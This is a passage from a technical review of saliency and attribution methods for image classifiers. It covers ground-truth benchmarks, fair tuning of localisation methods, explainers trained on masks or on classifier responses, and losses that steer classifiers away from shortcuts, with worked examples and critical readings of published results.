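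The two maps also count against the idea that LRP simply marks whatever stands out, because the tag was equally conspicuous in both cases and only one map marked it. This evidence is limited, since Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two classifiers. Clark and colleagues' statement that they tested LRP with the settings that had marked the horse watermark is only partly right, because the 2019 study used the αβ settings for the neural network, whose map did not mark the tag.

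Another finding from 2019 is harder to explain by conspicuousness. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a procedure they call SpRAy to group similar heatmaps within each class. For aeroplanes, this showed that the neural network was using the padding, the strips added at the edges to make each photograph square. These strips are inconspicuous in aeroplane pictures, where they are mostly plain blue sky, and people who had looked through the heatmaps one by one had missed them. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

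The horse case therefore supports using heatmaps to find possible flaws that can then be tested. It doesn't support the stronger claim in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that, in the extreme case, an explanation of a single test image can expose a classifier's reliance on the tag. By that standard, the cat and dog networks that had never seen a watermark would have appeared to rely on one. The same caution applies to *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), which reports that a VGG-16 network trained on the PASCAL photographs also gave the horse tag a high score, and takes this as confirmation that the network depends on the tag. It may well, but Lapuschkin and colleagues' network didn't, and a high score on a conspicuous tag can't show whether a network depends on it.

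### Benchmarks whose evidence stands out

If heatmaps favour conspicuous pixels, a benchmark with conspicuous evidence will give them misleadingly high scores. Clark and colleagues mention medical images with artificial lesions added, and *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024), a platform for comparing explanation methods, includes one such dataset. Each image is a slice of a healthy brain with three to five pale artificial lesions, which the classifier has to classify as round or irregular. The mask covers the lesions, so a map of bright spots would score well even if it contained no information about the lesions' shape.

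Clark and colleagues want new benchmarks in which the evidence blends into its surroundings. Such benchmarks would test more fairly whether a method can find subtle evidence, but many real artefacts, such as text on an X-ray, stand out, and methods must handle those too. Alternatively, a benchmark can keep the evidence conspicuous and add something equally conspicuous but unrelated to the label. CLEVR-XAI already does this by including several similar solids, and Yang and Kim's comparison of two networks provides a similar control.

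Wilming and colleagues' own benchmark has a decoy too. Its images are 8 × 8 pixels, with two blobs on the left that depend on the class and two blobs of the same size along the top that don't. Most of the methods they tested on linear classifiers failed to distinguish the two pairs. But the pairs overlap in the top left corner, so the classifier has to use the decoy to remove interference from the signal, and a faithful map should mark both. A decoy meant to expose maps that merely mark conspicuous pixels shouldn't overlap with the evidence or share its noise. If it is the same size and brightness as the evidence, a map that follows brightness alone will get a mass accuracy of about one half, compared with close to 1 without the decoy.

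## Using ground truth to choose, tune and train explanation methods

Experimenters can use ground truth to decide how to make heatmaps, as well as to score finished ones. Without changing the classifier, they can reject a method, choose its settings, or train a model to produce the maps. Fitting a method more closely to the ground-truth masks makes its maps match them better, but a match then reveals less about the classifier.

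### Rejecting methods and scores

The simplest use of ground truth is to reject a method that fails on images where the experimenter knows the answer. Calling the method unfaithful requires a mask of the region the classifier uses, which outlines on ordinary photographs don't provide. The version that failed must also be the one the user would apply. Integrated Gradients failed on the colour-counting network with a black reference input but passed with the true background colour. That is a reason to reject the black reference for that network, but not the whole method. The cause of the failure must also be present in the user's own network. Grad-CAM's averaging causes failures in some networks but does no harm in an ordinary ResNet.

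Choosing the best of many methods also requires a second set of images. Suppose 16 methods each have a 50% chance of a hit on every image, independently. On 100 images, the highest score among them will average about 59% by luck alone, but the method that got it will average 50% on new images.

Ground truth can reveal flaws in scores as well as in explanation methods. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* used its planted shapes to check several scores that need no mask. Average Drop, for example, multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how far the probability of the class falls. A heatmap of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect result. ADCC, a composite score, adds a penalty for marking too much, but a heatmap that is 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels can still do well on it.

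Average Drop agreed least with the ground truth of all the scores. The paper's own composite score, ARCC, agreed best on the planted shapes. On the *FunnyBirds* images, it did no better than ROAD, one of its three components, which compares the effects of removing the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring pixels. So ARCC's lead over ROAD may not carry over to other images.

### Equal tuning for localisation methods

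Most methods have settings to choose, such as the layer, the threshold, the amount of smoothing and the reference input. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) showed how much the choice of settings can distort a comparison. They studied methods that learn to locate objects from class labels alone. The oldest, class activation mapping (CAM, 2016), takes the class's score in each cell of the network's last grid, before the network averages the cells into a logit. Later papers reported large improvements; on bird photographs, the share of images given both the right class and a good box rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

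Choe and colleagues traced much of this progress to tuning. Although the task officially allows only class labels, researchers had tuned their methods on images with bounding boxes, sometimes even the test images. Many had also applied one fixed threshold, usually 0.2, to maps with different score distributions.

Suppose a cow's head takes up a quarter of the cow's area in an image. One heatmap gives the head 1, the rest of the cow 0.15 and the background 0.05. A second gives them 1, 0.5 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.2, the first map marks only the head and has an IoU of 0.25, while the second marks the whole cow and has an IoU of 1. At a threshold of 0.1, both mark the whole cow and have an IoU of 1.

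Choe and colleagues tuned CAM and five later methods equally. For each combination of method, network and dataset, they tried 30 random settings, kept the one that did best on a small annotated set, and tested it on other images. The table shows averages over three networks. For ImageNet and the bird dataset, it gives the percentage of images with a box IoU of at least 0.5 at the best threshold. For OpenImages, which has object outlines, it gives the average precision over all thresholds.

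| | ImageNet | Birds | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM (2016) | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| HaS (2017) | 63.4 | 70.7 | 57.8 |
| ACoL (2018) | 62.1 | 68.2 | 58.4 |
| SPG (2018) | 63.5 | 66.0 | 58.6 |
| ADL (2019) | 62.1 | 70.8 | 58.2 |
| CutMix (2019) | 63.8 | 68.4 | 59.5 |
| Blob at the centre of every image | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| Model trained on the annotated set | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

Averaged over the three collections, the best later method beat CAM by 0.2 points. Tuning mattered, since 66% of the random settings on the birds did worse than the blob. But the annotations were more useful for training than for tuning. A simple model trained on the small set used to tune the other methods beat all of them, and on the birds and OpenImages it needed only one or two annotated images per class to beat CAM. If the only goal is to find the object, it is therefore better to train a model to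 do that, as Arun and colleagues advised for lesions.

The later methods change how the classifier is trained, so this comparison is weak evidence about how to explain a fixed classifier. A longer version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), also tests several attribution methods on the same networks as CAM. On OpenImages, CAM scored 60.5, Integrated Gradients 57.5 and the gradient 54.8. SmoothGrad scored about 45, no better than the central blob at 46.7. The settings that did best on the tuning images also tended to do best on the test images, so tuning carries over to new images of the same kind.

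Tuning for localisation can make a map less faithful. The study used annotated images to choose how much blur to apply for the attribution methods, and very wide blurs worked best. A wide blur fills in the object, so the map matches the object's outline better even if the classifier didn't use the filled-in parts. Blurring is easier to justify when the ground truth concerns the classifier rather than the object's outline, as in the grids of Rao and colleagues.

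Choe and colleagues also prove that class labels can't always determine where an object ends. Suppose that duck photographs contain 90% of the patches showing a duck's head, 70% of those showing water and 50% of those showing a duck's feet. A map that scores patches by these percentages ranks water above feet, so any threshold that keeps the feet also keeps the water. Only an annotation can show that the feet belong to the duck. Tuning on object outlines therefore penalises maps that mark the water, even when the classifier uses the water to identify ducks.

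### Correcting for suppressors

Knowledge of how a method fails can also guide the design of a better one. PatternLocal, the method from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, aims to keep suppressor variables out of heatmaps. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the image, as LIME does. This gives each pixel or patch a weight.
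2. Apply the linear model to real training images, giving more influence to those that resemble the image. Call its output ŷ.
3. Score each feature by how strongly it varies with ŷ across those images:

score of feature i = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / (Var(ŷ) + λ)

Here λ is a constant that keeps the scores stable. In the example of the object and the wall, x₁ = z + d, x₂ = d and the classifier computes x₁ − x₂. The linear model's weights are 1 and −1, and its output is z, the object's own brightness. The wall pixel doesn't vary with z, so the scores are 1 and 0 when λ is zero and every training image counts equally.

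The correction depends on how many training images count as similar. For the image (2, 1), the three nearest images, including itself, are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and their outputs are 1, 0 and 0. With only these three, the scores are 0.5 and −0.5, so the wall is again as prominent as the object. The paper proves that a suppressor gets exactly zero in a small non-linear example, but the proof assumes that features vary together near the image just as they do in the whole dataset, which isn't true in a narrow neighbourhood.

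PatternLocal can also mark pixels that the classifier ignores. If a third pixel always equals pixel 1, it gets the same score as pixel 1 even if its weight is zero. To explain the model and not the task, the paper uses the classifier's output ŷ instead of the true label. But an accurate classifier's output closely follows the label, so a watermark associated with the label could score highly even if the classifier had learned to ignore it. PatternLocal's maps are therefore closer to the informative region than to the region the classifier uses.

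On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods in the XOR and moving tasks. But edge filters did as well or better in the moving task with smoothed noise. Results on brain slices with artificial lesions were mixed. The table shows these results converted to the scores introduced earlier, so higher is better.

| | Earth mover's score, whole map | Mass accuracy, whole map | Earth mover's score, only values above 0.9 | Mass accuracy, only values above 0.9 |
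|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The results on the brain slices don't support the paper's conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods on both benchmarks. On whole maps, PatternLocal did worse than the edge filter. It had the best earth mover's score only after the researchers discarded everything below 0.9. Even then, Integrated Gradients had a much higher mass accuracy, though it varied greatly between images.

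The tuning was also unequal. For each dataset and noise level, the researchers ran up to 200 trials per method to find the settings whose heatmaps best matched the masks of validation images. PatternLocal had four settings to adjust, LIME had one, and Integrated Gradients had two, which controlled only how it approximated the integral and not its reference input. A hospital could not tune this way on ordinary scans, because they do not come with such masks.

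### Refining class activation maps

Applying Grad-CAM or a related method to an earlier layer gives a map that is finer but also noisier and less specific to the class. RefineCAM, from *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, makes a map at an early layer and at several deeper ones, enlarges them all to the size of the image, and multiplies them pixel by pixel. A pixel on the object with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 gets a combined score of 0.65, while a pixel on a background edge with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 gets 0.009. A pixel that scores zero at any layer also scores zero in the final map.

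On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, this raised the ARCC score in 13 of 20 combinations of five methods and four networks. The score for Grad-CAM++ rose from 0.37 to 0.51 on ResNet-18 but fell from 0.15 to 0.07 on the transformer Swin-Tiny. Guided Grad-CAM got worse on all four networks.

Some of the gain may come from the scoring, because ARCC gives higher scores to maps that mark little of the image, and multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 makes a map mark less. The comparison also starts from early-layer maps, which few people use. The masks of the planted shapes helped to validate ARCC, which was then used to score RefineCAM on photographs without masks. Comparing RefineCAM's maps directly with the planted masks would be more convincing.

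### An explainer that learns to segment

Annotations have the most influence when they serve as training targets. Suppose someone trains a network, the explainer, to take a photograph and output a heatmap that matches the outline of the object. Two classifiers label the same photographs equally well, one by using the cow and the other by using the grass. Because the photographs and outlines are the same, training produces the same explainer for both classifiers, one that has learned to segment cows. For the second classifier, it will mark the cow and leave out the grass that determined the prediction.

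Giving the explainer access to the classifier's internal layers doesn't solve this, because a network that relies on grass may still contain feature maps that respond to cows, and training on outlines will favour those maps. Testing on new annotated photographs doesn't reveal the fault either. An explainer that segments objects well will match the new outlines too, while a faithful map of the grass would score badly.

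An experiment by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, suggests that the danger is real. They took the feature maps and gradients that Grad-CAM uses and trained the functions and smoothing filters that combine them, so that the heatmaps resembled records of where people looked. For image classifiers, the heatmaps became more plausible but less faithful on deletion and insertion tests. For object detectors, which also have to locate each object, both plausibility and faithfulness improved, probably because a detector has to rely more on the objects themselves, which is where people look.

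### Training on the classifier's responses

An explainer can learn without outlines if its training depends on how the classifier responds to altered images. Stalder and colleagues kept the classifier frozen and trained an explainer that outputs a mask for each class. The training rewards masks that let the classifier recognise the labelled objects from the marked pixels alone and make its predictions from the remaining pixels as uncertain as possible. It also penalises large or ragged masks.

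In photographs of trains, this explainer also marked the tracks, which a segmenter would have left out. Stalder and colleagues suggest that the classifier had learned to use tracks because most of the training photographs of trains show them. This is plausible, and covering the tracks would test it. The designers made the explainer prefer smooth, compact masks, which could make the maps look more like objects than the classifier's evidence does. The explainer's training also uses the true labels instead of the classifier's predictions, so it suits accurate classifiers better than ones that make many mistakes.

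*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer directly on the deletion and insertion tests. Sorting pixels is abrupt and gives no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the explainer scored 0.138 on deletion, where lower is better, and 0.611 on insertion, where higher is better. TIS, a method that removes patches from the transformer's input, scored 0.142 and 0.638. The explainer took 0.016 seconds per image, compared with 1.167 seconds for TIS. Three further training steps on each test image took about half a second and improved the explainer's scores to 0.122 and 0.649.

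An explainer trained on a test can also learn to exploit the test's weaknesses. Schinagl and colleagues warn that an explainer trained on single pixels could learn to exploit quirks of the classifier, so they rank larger regions, vary the grid that defines them and penalise isolated peaks. They acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies and depend on the reference image. The sharp outlines in their maps aren't evidence of faithfulness, because the explainer is built on a separate, larger image network that could find an object's edges even if the classifier didn't use them.

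Freezing the classifier prevents a worse failure. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, examined methods that train a selector, which chooses the important pixels, together with a new predictor, which predicts the class from those pixels. On handwritten digits, one such method was 96.0% accurate with a single pixel per image. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the class in its choice of pixel, as if the top left corner meant 0 and the next pixel meant 1.

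*Hide&amp;Seek* (2026) proves that a subtler version of this leak is possible, in which the selector omits a relevant feature whenever its value falls in a certain range. The omission then reveals that the value is in that range.

The remove-and-retrain test can miss such codes because the new network can learn them too. Jethani and colleagues instead train an evaluator on images with randomly hidden pixels, so it is never trained on the selector's code. If the evaluator can't classify the digit from the selected pixels, the selector was probably encoding the answer in its choice of pixels.

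*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) describes another safeguard, which detects low-quality maps from a trained explainer and improves them with further computation. This helps when the explainer imitates a good method poorly, but not when its training target was wrong.

### Which masks are safe to train on

Object outlines are safe targets for a model that finds objects, but not for one that explains classifiers, because the outlines stay the same whichever classifier is being explained. Masks of the informative region have the same flaw, since they depend on the data and not on the classifier.

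Masks of the region a classifier uses are the right target for training an explainer, but only if they differ between classifiers. If every classifier in the training set uses the object, the explainer can learn the shortcut of always marking the object, just as a cow classifier can learn to rely on grass. The training set therefore needs to pair the same image with different masks, from classifiers known to use different parts of it. A frozen classifier's measured responses to altered images are a reasonable substitute if its own training included images altered in the same way, as with *FunnyBirds*.

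A held-out test for the fault needs a classifier that relies on the background even when there is a conspicuous object in the image. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, by Adebayo and colleagues, comes close with its images of dogs and birds, but each kind of animal always appeared on the same background, so the classifier could have used the animals too.

Yang and Kim's pasted objects avoid this problem because they appear in every kind of scene. For the same image, these are the shares of the score that should fall on the object in their two networks:

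| | Network that classifies the object | Network that classifies the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful explainer | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Explainer that segments objects | Near 1 | Near 1 |

Ordinary annotated photographs test only the first column, where the two explainers look the same. The scenes should also be of kinds the explainer wasn't trained on, because otherwise it may have memorised which backgrounds to mark.

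An explainer trained on planted tags could have the opposite fault and mark every tag, whether or not the network relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues' comparison of normal and tag-reliant networks would reveal this, because the explainer would mark the tag equally strongly for both.

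## Training classifiers to rely on annotated evidence

Training an explainer on masks doesn't change the classifier. A developer whose classifier recognises cows by the grass may prefer to change it, for example by computing heatmaps during its training and adding a penalty to the loss whenever a map marks the wrong pixels. The penalty is meant to make the classifier use the cow, but a map that falls on the cow doesn't guarantee this, because X-ray classifiers with equal accuracy can have very different maps.

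### Penalising gradients outside the mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the best-known penalty. An annotator marks the pixels that should not matter, so Aᵢ is 1 for those pixels and 0 for the rest. The loss for one image is

−log p_y + λ₁ Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂/∂xᵢ Σₖ log pₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

Here pₖ is the probability of class k, y is the correct class, and the θⱼ are the network's parameters. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, the second penalises gradients on the marked pixels, and the third keeps the parameters small. Ross and colleagues shrink gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging them on relevant ones because even relevant pixels should often have small gradients far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be.

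Suppose an image has two pixels, one on a cow and one on a watermark that the annotator marked as irrelevant. The logit for "cow" is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both pixel values and both weights are 1, so the logit is 2 and the probability p of "cow" is 0.88. With two classes, the derivative in the penalty simplifies to (1 − 2p)w₂. The table shows one step of gradient descent with λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 0 and a step size of 0.1.

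| | Cow pixel | Watermark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of the cross-entropy | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Slope of the penalty | 0.32 | 1.48 |
| Weight after | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Without the penalty, both weights would rise to 1.01. The penalty mainly lowers the watermark's weight, but it also lowers the cow's, because a less confident prediction brings the factor (1 − 2p) closer to zero. In a linear model, once the watermark's weight reaches zero, the watermark can't affect any prediction.

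Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, in which each handwritten digit has a small grey square in one corner. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. The same design reached 96% on digits without squares, and the penalty raised test accuracy on Decoy MNIST to that level.

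Validation accuracy is a poor basis for choosing the penalty strength, λ₁, because validation images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the cross-entropy. They also describe a version that needs no annotations. It trains a second network to find a different rule by penalising its gradients at the pixels where the first network's gradients were largest. On Decoy MNIST, one round was enough to recover normal accuracy.

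### Boxes instead of outlines

Other losses differ in how they treat the pixels inside the mask. Suppose a photograph has three pixels, which show a cow, grass inside the box around the cow, and grass outside the box. The mask is (1, 1, 0). A squared-difference loss averages the squared differences between the map and the mask. An outside-only loss adds up the squared scores outside the mask, which applies Ross and colleagues' idea to any method's map. The energy loss is the negative of the mass accuracy.

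| Map | Squared difference | Outside only | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow only: (1, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 0 | −1 |
| Whole box: (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Cow and outside grass: (1, 0, 1) | 0.67 | 1 | −0.5 |

Lower is better in every column. The squared-difference loss is lower for a classifier that also uses the grass inside the box, while the other two losses are the same either way. Even with a precise outline of the cow, the squared-difference loss would push the classifier to use every part of the cow equally.

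Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four losses on PASCAL VOC and COCO photographs. They used absolute differences where the example uses squared ones. The energy loss gave the best mass accuracy and the difference loss gave the best IoU, as expected, since each loss is close to the score it improved. When they made the training boxes up to 50% larger, the energy loss did about as well as before, but the difference loss did much worse.

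They also found that training with boxes on only 25 VOC photographs, or 1% of the training set, raised mass accuracy by up to 23 percentage points, while F1, the measure of classification accuracy, fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the photographs did nearly as well as boxes on all of them. Rao and colleagues used outlines only to check the results, so their study doesn't show whether training on outlines would be worth the extra annotation work. Segmentation models can draw outlines with little manual work, but *From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports that these outlines can be imprecise and may make the classifier worse.

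On ordinary test photographs, better localisation usually came with somewhat lower accuracy. Backgrounds still help classify photographs that resemble the training set, so the lower accuracy isn't necessarily a fault.

### Accuracy when the shortcut stops working

The benefit should appear when the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Rao and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds-100, where every training photograph shows a waterbird on water or a landbird on land, but the test photographs show both kinds of bird on both backgrounds. With boxes on 1% of the training images, the energy loss raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, which is not much better than guessing between two classes. When they reversed the task, so that the network classified the background and the mask covered everything outside the box, the loss raised accuracy on the hardest group from 56.6% to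 62.8%.

A penalty on gradients can fail because it acts only at the training images. Suppose a watermark pixel x is always 0 or 1 in training, and part of the network computes

f(x) = ReLU(10x − 4.5) − ReLU(10x − 5.5)

This function is 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1, but it is flat at both points. The gradient, and therefore the penalty, is zero on every training image, even though removing the watermark changes the output from 1 to 0. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for a simple family of smooth functions. Even if the gradient for the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, changing that feature can still change the output unless the function is very smooth overall.

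Their alternative is to alter the irrelevant pixels during training and require the right answer anyway:

loss(x) + α × max loss(x + ε)

The maximum is over all changes ε that affect only the marked pixels, each by at most κ. With κ = 1, this loss would detect reliance on the watermark above. In practice, an algorithm searches for a harmful change and may miss the worst one, especially when many pixels are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues therefore also combined the two methods. The table gives the percent accuracy on the worst group of test images.

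| | Digits with a decoy | Plant leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Altered pixels | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

The decoy here fills half the image, which makes the task harder than Ross and colleagues' version. Heo and colleagues replaced the background of each leaf test image with a constant colour, so accuracy measures how well the network performs without the original background.

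About half of the harmless lesions in the unedited skin images have a coloured patch beside them, and the cancerous ones don't. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Some of that fall may come from removing the shortcut, since a network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer gets many cancers right for the wrong reason. Even with both methods combined, accuracy on harmless lesions was 98.8% with a patch and 69.6% without. Heo and colleagues think the images with patches may be easier for other reasons, so the gap doesn't measure how much the network still relies on the patch.

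Later work also supports training of this kind. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) combines protection against shortcuts with a requirement that explanations be robust, and reports 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways to correct shortcuts when data are scarce. Methods based on explanations generally did better than two that don't use them, judged by accuracy on separate groups of images.

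### What the constraints do in theory

Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, explain why annotations can reduce the number of labelled examples a classifier needs. A constraint on explanations rules out some classifiers, and a smaller set of candidates leaves less room for one that fits the training data by luck. Suppose h fits n labelled examples best among the classifiers that satisfy the constraint on the annotated examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

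error(h) ≤ error(h*) + 2Rₙ(H′) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

H′ is the set of classifiers that approximately satisfy the constraint on new data, and h* is the best classifier in a slightly stricter set. Rₙ measures how easily a set of classifiers can fit random labels on n examples. A tighter constraint lowers Rₙ, but it may exclude the best classifier and so raise error(h*). If annotators leave useful evidence outside the mask, the constraint can make the trained classifier less accurate overall.

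For linear classifiers, Pukdee and colleagues consider a constraint that keeps the gradient within an angle τ of a known target. When there are many features, this multiplies the usual bound on Rₙ by about sin τ. For an angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, the bound is ten times smaller. The bound shrinks with the square root of n, so getting the same reduction from labels alone would take a hundred times as many labels. But knowing the gradient's direction this closely gives far more information than a mask, which shows only where the gradient should be zero.

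The theorem also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't guarantee better accuracy after a shortcut disappears. And a model that satisfies the constraint on the annotated examples may not satisfy it on others. In an experiment with small two-layer networks, adding a simple penalty to the loss was less effective at producing the desired gradients on new data than Pukdee and colleagues' method, which alternates between fitting the labels and moving towards a model that satisfies the constraint.

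### Training on where people click

Annotations for ImageNet can come from ClickMe, a game in which a player uncovers the parts of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object while a neural network tries to name it. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) used the resulting maps of 196,499 images. They first compared the gradient maps of 84 networks with the human maps, on a scale where 100% means that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. The best network reached 38%. An average of all the human maps, which mostly marks the centre of the image, scored at least as well as half of the networks.

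They then trained four networks with a loss that compares the gradient map with the human map at several resolutions. For a vision transformer, agreement rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and ImageNet accuracy rose by about 4 points.

Fel and colleagues also tested behaviour without using the network's heatmaps. They showed people and networks photographs in which between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels were visible, and asked whether there was an animal. People had about half a second to answer. After training on the click maps, the transformer's accuracy rose with the visible fraction much as people's did, although nobody had trained it to do this. This result is better evidence of a real change than the higher agreement between maps, because the experimenters controlled which pixels the network could see.

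Training on human maps might change a network in general ways even if the maps belong to other images. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) controls for this by training one transformer on records of where people looked and another on the same records assigned to the wrong images. The first transformer's maps agreed better with where people looked, so the match between record and image affected the maps, which are all this comparison covers.

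### Rewarding vision-language models for their maps

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The heatmap adds up the direct contributions of each image patch to the model's logits, tracing them through the reasoning text the model writes before answering. In training, the model writes eight responses to each question. Each response earns a reward for being correct, for using the required format and for the share of its map that falls inside an annotated box. Training then makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely.

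Gong and colleagues trained models on 8,080 questions with boxes. This table compares versions with seven billion parameters.

| | Share of the map in the box | Highest point in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Trained without the map reward | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| Trained with the map reward | 30.1% | 38.6% |

More than half of the improvement came without the map reward, so the fair comparison is between the last two rows. The map reward also raised average performance on nine question-answering benchmarks by 1.5%. A model trained on the map reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, came within 0.6% of the full version.

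The better answers suggest that training changed more than the models' maps. But Gong and colleagues measure faithfulness by how well a model's map agrees with the boxes, which is a measure of plausibility. Their heatmap method did about as well as the best alternatives in deletion and insertion tests, but they report these tests for an original model, not for one trained to improve its maps. The method also ignores indirect contributions between patches and words. These may be small in an ordinary model, but training on the map could make a model rely on them more. Comparing the effect of covering the box with that of covering an equally large area elsewhere would show whether the trained model's answers depend more on the boxed region.

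### Does a better map mean better reasons?

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this with two sets of chest X-rays. In one, the label was an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in training came from one of two hospital collections. In the other, the label was pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients had X-rays taken from the same direction, front or back. The test images reversed both patterns, so a classifier that relied on them would do badly.

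The table includes Ross and colleagues' penalty and three other methods. GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits outside the mask. ActDiff trains the network to respond similarly to an X-ray and a copy whose pixels outside the mask are shuffled. The last method trains only on these shuffled copies. The IoU columns are for gradient and occlusion maps.

| | Heart: AUC | IoU, gradient | IoU, occlusion | Pneumonia: AUC | IoU, gradient | IoU, occlusion |
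|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

For enlarged heart, training on shuffled copies gave the best AUC but did not improve the maps. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the maps moved further from the masks. GradMask gave the best gradient maps for pneumonia, but its AUC was no better than guessing and its occlusion maps did not improve. GradMask trains on gradients, so its penalty may have changed the gradient maps more than the network's use of the annotated region. Ross and colleagues' penalty did little in either task, possibly because the factor (1 − 2p) removes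 the penalty whenever a two-class network is undecided.

Viviano and colleagues now doubt that heatmaps can diagnose whether a model has learned a shortcut. Their results show that the maps and the AUC can move in opposite directions, but they acknowledge testing only small medical datasets with extreme shortcuts. In their artificial images, where the network had to count crosses and the shortcut was a box in a corner, better maps came with better accuracy, probably because the box has its own location. The direction of an X-ray changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the lungs, so a classifier can detect that shortcut entirely from pixels inside the mask.

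A network can also improve its Grad-CAM map while still using pixels outside the mask. In a deep network, each cell of the map can receive information from a much wider area than it covers. A network could therefore carry information about a hospital's tag into a cell over the lungs, and the map would mark the lungs. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) reports that networks easily learn to break the link between cells and positions when training optimises such maps, a problem known as spurious mapping.

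More recent results also show maps improving more than predictions. In *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026), a study of medical images, guidance increased the share of one network's Grad-CAM map that fell in the annotated regions, with the measure rising from 0.140 to 0.553. Classification scores varied by only about 0.02 to 0.04 across each network's guided settings. These results could mean that the network switched to equally useful evidence or that only its map changed. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) trained on the difference between the maps for two classes, which should avoid the problem of shared shifts in the logits. On new kinds of data, the AUC for detecting synthetic faces rose from 0.602 to 0.651, but detection of fake irises showed no such gain. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) warns that training towards annotated regions may improve how explanations look without improving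 the decision process.

### Edits that test what the classifier uses

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) uses additional datasets, rather than heatmaps, to test whether its models learned the annotated reasons. A model can do well on these datasets by applying those reasons, and the paper's own models almost always did best. This is a sensible test of the whole model, but editing individual images is more direct.

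For a suspected tag on an X-ray, the experimenter can make four versions of each scan, with and without the lesion and with and without the tag, and run the classifier on all of them before and after the guided training. These invented logits for "disease" show how the results might look:

| | Before guidance | After, only the map changed | After, reliance changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion and tag | 8 | 8 | 5 |
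| Lesion only | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Tag only | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Before guidance, the tag raises the logit by 6 and the lesion by 2. These effects are unchanged in the middle column, so the classifier still relies on the tag even though its heatmap is now cleaner. In the last column, only the lesion affects the logit.

All four versions are needed because, if either the tag or the lesion is enough for the diagnosis, only the scan with the tag alone reveals the shortcut. Removing the lesion also tests whether guidance has made the classifier insensitive to everything. Heo and colleagues found that the gradient penalty weakened their network's response to the digits as well as to the decoy.

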